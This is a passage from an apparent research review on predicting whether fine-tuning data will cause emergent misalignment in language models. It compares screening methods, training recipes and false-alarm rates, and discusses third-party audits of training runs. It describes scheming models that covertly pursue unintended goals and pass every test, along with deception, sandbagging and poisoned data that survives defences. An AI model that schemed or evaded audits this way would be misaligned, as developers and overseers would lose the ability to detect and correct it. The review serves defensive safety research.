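| Sparse autoencoder on preference pairs | Activations | No | Cluster of pairs | Changes in the model's answers after DPO | In part, since the researchers picked the narrow cases |
| Injected average activation | Activations | Yes, by the choice of test questions | Dataset | Answers after fine-tuning | No |
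| Language model reading the data | None | From a list of eight, or not at all | Dataset | The behaviour each dataset was selected to cause | Yes, but every dataset had an effect |
| Decomposed forecaster | Answers to 200 questions per trait | Yes | Dataset | A significant rise in misaligned multiple-choice answers | Yes |
| SALVE | Weights | No | Dataset | The trait planted in the data | Yes, for the auditor |

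Only Chen and colleagues, who built the decomposed forecaster, compared blind forecasts with trained models on both harmful and harmless data. The other results show that a method can detect a signal, but they are weaker evidence about how often it would mislead a developer.

Across the tests, pooling evidence over many rows worked better than judging each row alone. Telling which of two datasets pushes a trait harder also seems easier than predicting the size of the change, at least on questions unlike those in the data. The methods differ most on data with no visible trace of the trait. A reader finds nothing in a list of numbers written by a model that loves cats, but SALVE usually identified the preference for cats. Reading the data may be enough to find visible faults, and an outside auditor can do this even when the target model is proprietary.

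Nobody appears to have run all these methods on the same datasets. In place of injection, Chen and colleagues tested the rate at which the original model chose misaligned answers, which they considered the closest substitute. On its own, this rate did worse than chance (AUROC 0.410). The result is weak evidence about injection, because the rate is the same for every dataset, whereas injection uses the data.

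The DSSE-1 collection would suit a direct comparison. Ye and colleagues have reported results on it only for people and language models, but they selected the datasets with a small open model, so anyone can record its activations. The comparison would also need harmless datasets to measure false alarms, and could start with the 40 random samples of ordinary data that the researchers used to set thresholds for DSSE-1.1. Methods that compare chosen and rejected answers would need a separate collection, because the DSSE-1 datasets contain only example answers.

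### The same data with another model or recipe

A screen that scored only the data would give the same forecast for every target model, and for insecure code that forecast would often be wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, with two training runs for each. Two models became misaligned in both runs, three in one run, and seven in neither. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead, all twelve became misaligned.

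The length of training mattered as well. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that did not score significantly worse than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had by then learned at least 90% of the intended skill, writing insecure code. In the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. Stopping early would therefore usually have avoided the misalignment with little loss of the intended skill.

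However, a developer could not have chosen the stopping point in advance. It ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and changing the random seed moved it from step 24 to step 12 for Qwen3-235B. An early-stopped model may also keep some of the tendency. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Early stopping failed on the bad medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 39% of training progress on average, and no model could reach 90% of the intended skill without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad medical advice is too close to the harms their test measures, whereas insecure code is further from them.

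A result on financial advice fits this explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. They found no schedule that fitted the data equally well and left the model clearly better aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and removed about three quarters of the misalignment by cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default, while keeping 98% of the task performance.

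The choice of layers to train can change how far a habit spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and measured how unsafe advice on one subject carried over to others. In all ten pairs of subjects, unsafe advice on the other subject rose less steeply with unsafe advice on the trained subject when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so these settings reduced the spread by weakening what the model learned. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

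Mukherjee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at different depths without training it, and did not see the same decline in slope. Any screen that uses steering as a stand-in for training may therefore be unreliable, since the two can spread a trait in different ways.

The objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to optimise, is another part of the recipe. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on harmless data from mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity under six objectives. They then measured how far the models endorsed "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). With 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, endorsement rose clearly under ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. It did not rise significantly under either of two other objectives:

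- ORPO combines learning from example answers with a preference for chosen answers over rejected ones.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from its original output probabilities.

Llama 3.1 8B remained stable under ORPO, but after 800,000 tokens of mathematics training it reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting.

The six runs did not use exactly the same data, because DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers marked as rejected. This difference cannot fully explain ORPO's stability, since DPO used those answers too and still drifted. A more serious limit is that the measure relies on models' descriptions of themselves, which Weckauff and colleagues found can differ from their behavior. The paper's claim that the objectives also differ in resistance to jailbreaks depends on the amount of training. Averaged over all amounts, attacks on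 the mathematics models succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.5% with the KL penalty, the opposite of what one would expect from the results at large amounts of training.

LoRA and full fine-tuning may also differ in their effect on personas. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. LoRA training moved the model's activations along a misalignment direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A projection difference would have been the same in both cases, because it depends only on the data and the original model. Mukherjee and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of training in how unsafe advice spreads, so Drake and Eberstadt's result may be specific to certain data or models.

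Part of the effect of fine-tuning can be predicted from the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the original model's activations on two sets of test questions, 320 about harm and 1,414 that ordinary users might ask. They measured how strongly each activation pointed in the direction of each of 150 randomly chosen ones. A simple linear model using these measurements predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the questions' alignment scores after fine-tuning.

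This method predicts which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly, not which datasets are harmful. It needs scores from a fine-tuned model to learn from, so it can't screen data before training. After training, an auditor could score a few hundred answers, use the method to predict which kinds of question will score worst, and concentrate on those. A forecast made before training is meaningful only for a stated model, objective and length of training, so a developer who changes any of these needs a new one.

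### Different changes behind the same score

Even with the model and recipe fixed, researchers have not settled what a screen should predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared its scores for eight behaviours with the usual headline rate, which is the share of misaligned answers to the eight open questions from the insecure-code work. Fine-tuning eight models on thirteen datasets gave 104 fine-tuned models, and 1,317 pairs of these had identical headline rates. In 68% of those pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). When the test items were resampled for a single model, the largest difference was typically only 0.07. The paired models differed most often on deception.

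About a quarter of the 5,356 possible pairs among the 104 models had exactly the same rate. In many of these pairs, both models probably scored zero or nearly zero. If so, the result mainly shows how much models with a headline rate of zero can still differ. At the highest rates, the models' profiles looked more alike.

The headline rate is still a good guide to the overall amount of change. Its rank correlation with the average of the eight behaviours was 0.84, and models with identical rates typically differed in that average by only 0.04. A developer who wants to know whether a dataset will change the model at all could reasonably ask for a forecast of the headline rate, but one worried about deception should ask for a forecast of deception specifically.

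Separate scores for each behaviour bring their own problems. The benchmark divides each rise by the room left for it to rise:

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 60% of the test items before training and 77% afterwards. Its score is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. A behaviour that rises from 0% to 17% scores only 0.17, although the increase in percentage points is the same. The models in the study had deception rates between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so deception stands out partly because of how the score is scaled.

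A loss of ability can also look like a change of character. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest average change, lost almost seven points on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so some of its new false statements may be mistakes rather than signs of a changed character. The researchers trained each combination only once, so their error estimates leave out differences between training runs.

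Chen and colleagues checked how much their results depend on such choices. They estimated that 5.9% of the positive labels in their test would change if they sampled the models' answers again. The forecaster's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 when they ignored or relabelled the smallest increases. These checks make it unlikely that noise in the multiple-choice test explains the forecaster's success. They do not test whether the effects would recur if training were repeated, and about a third of the effects in Ye and colleagues' sample disappeared when it was. They also do not address the larger question of whether multiple-choice answers are the right thing to predict.

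### How often a warning would be right

The decomposed forecaster's balanced accuracy of 69.7% is the average of its sensitivity, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it clears. It is not the share of its warnings that are correct. The following example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both 69.7% and applies the forecaster to 1,000 cases.

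| | 22% of cases harmful | 2% of cases harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 153 | 14 |
| Harmful but cleared | 67 | 6 |
| Harmless but flagged | 236 | 297 |
| Harmless and cleared | 544 | 683 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 4.5% |
| Share of clearances that are right | 89% | 99% |

The first column uses the same proportion of harmful cases as Chen and colleagues' test, where each case was a combination of a model, a dataset and a failure mode. Even at that proportion, most flags would be false alarms. Clearances would be correct much more often, but 78% of the cases were harmless to begin with. In the second column, a developer who cleared every case without screening would be right 98% of the time.

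The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary fine-tuning data causes a harmful change. Such changes may not be rare. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Even the highest-rated answers caused some misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. But OpenAI's researchers found little emergent misalignment in models that were fine-tuned on human-written data and stayed coherent.

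A flag changes the odds of harm by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here a flag multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by 0.697/0.303, or 2.3, and a clearance divides them by the same amount. Splitting the 69.7% differently between sensitivity and specificity would not change the results much. For example, with a sensitivity of 59.4% and a specificity of 80%, 5.7% of flags would be right when 2% of cases are harmful. For half of the flags to be right at that rate, the screen would have to flag only 1.4% of harmless cases instead of 30.3%, while still catching as many harmful ones.

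Two screens could help if their mistakes were unrelated. Two flags would then multiply the odds of harm by 5.3, and about 10% of doubly flagged cases would be harmful in the 2% example. The gain would be smaller if the same features of the data, such as its format, misled both screens. Measuring that overlap is another reason to test several methods on the same datasets.

Checking for more traits makes false alarms more likely. At this specificity, a harmless dataset checked for all 16 of the benchmark's failure modes would receive almost five false flags on average. If the errors were independent, nearly every harmless dataset would receive at least one. The errors are probably related, since the forecaster's scores for different failure modes tend to rise together, but a rule that rejects any dataset with at least one flag would still reject far too many harmless ones.

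A developer can also use the forecaster's probabilities directly, without turning them into flags. In Chen and colleagues' test, the probabilities were within about five percentage points of the observed frequencies on average. They would be too high where harmful cases are rarer than in the test. If the proportion of harmful cases fell from 22% to 2% and nothing else changed, a forecast of 50% should become about 7%.

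A screen with these error rates can still save work. In the 2% example, the 311 cases it flags include 14 of the 20 harmful ones, while 311 cases chosen at random would include about six. The screen is useful for deciding which cases to audit first, as long as the developer doesn't treat the remaining 689 as safe.

### Using a screen in a safety assessment

When a screen flags data for a trait, a short trial run with the planned settings can show whether that trait has begun to rise. If it has, the developer can remove or rewrite the data, or train on it and test the model at several points. The final audit should then include questions about the trait, some of them in the format of the training data, because a change of character may appear only in that format.

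The screen and the audit together are more informative than either alone. Suppose the audit detects 80% of real changes, never raises a false alarm, and misses changes independently of the screen. In the earlier 22% example, 39% of flagged cases and 11% of cleared ones are harmful. After a clean audit, the chance of a harmful change falls to about 11% for a flagged case and 2.4% for a cleared one. A clean audit should therefore reassure a developer less if the screen flagged the data.

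When a screen clears a dataset, the result supports only a limited claim, for example that this screen found no sign that the data would make a particular model more sycophantic under the planned training. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know the screen's error rates on similar data. The claim is weaker still if someone may have tampered with the data, since Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that planted data could survive eleven dataset-level defences.

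Outside assessors could also use a screen. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July by an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposes that third parties examine how a company trained a model as well as the finished product. The proposal has three parts:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test copies of the model saved during training.
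- **Data inspections** examine fine-tuning datasets, reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards, and the model's recorded attempts at those tasks.
- **Process reviews** look at what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

The main concern behind the proposal is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A capable schemer might behave well in every test of the finished model, but earlier copies or the training data could contain evidence of how the problem arose. Apollo Research argues that developers have too little incentive to look for this evidence and that outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's own verdict. It acknowledges that the methods for these assessments still have to be worked out.

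Chen and colleagues suggest that their forecasts could help with audits of this kind. Companies guard their training data closely, so one option Apollo Research proposes is that the assessor send grading instructions to the developer, who runs them on its own machines and returns only the scores. A forecaster that reads data could work the same way. Screens that need activations could too, but the developer would have to run the assessor's code on the target model.

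There is little evidence that screens work against scheming. Chen and colleagues' forecaster covers related failure modes, such as deception and evading oversight, but the faults planted in its held-out data were sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. Much of the data inspected would also come from reinforcement learning, where the published screens are largely untested.

Apollo Research has also suggested a pilot study that could supply better evidence. The assessor and the developer would agree on two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and the developer would share only the data used between them. If members of the assessor's team who had not seen how the checkpoints behaved forecast the change from that data, the study would be a blind test on a company's real training data. It would also need stretches of training in which little changed,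 to measure false alarms.

In discussing process reviews, Apollo Research warns that when a developer keeps adjusting training in response to bad signs, the signs may disappear while the problem remains. The same can happen when a developer keeps editing data in response to a screen. Chen and colleagues' filtering method stops only once the forecast looks harmless, so the last forecast is bound to look good. Ye and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by re-scoring their datasets with models that had not been used to find them. A developer could similarly keep one screen out of the editing process, use it once on the final dataset, and report its result with the first forecast and the number of revisions.
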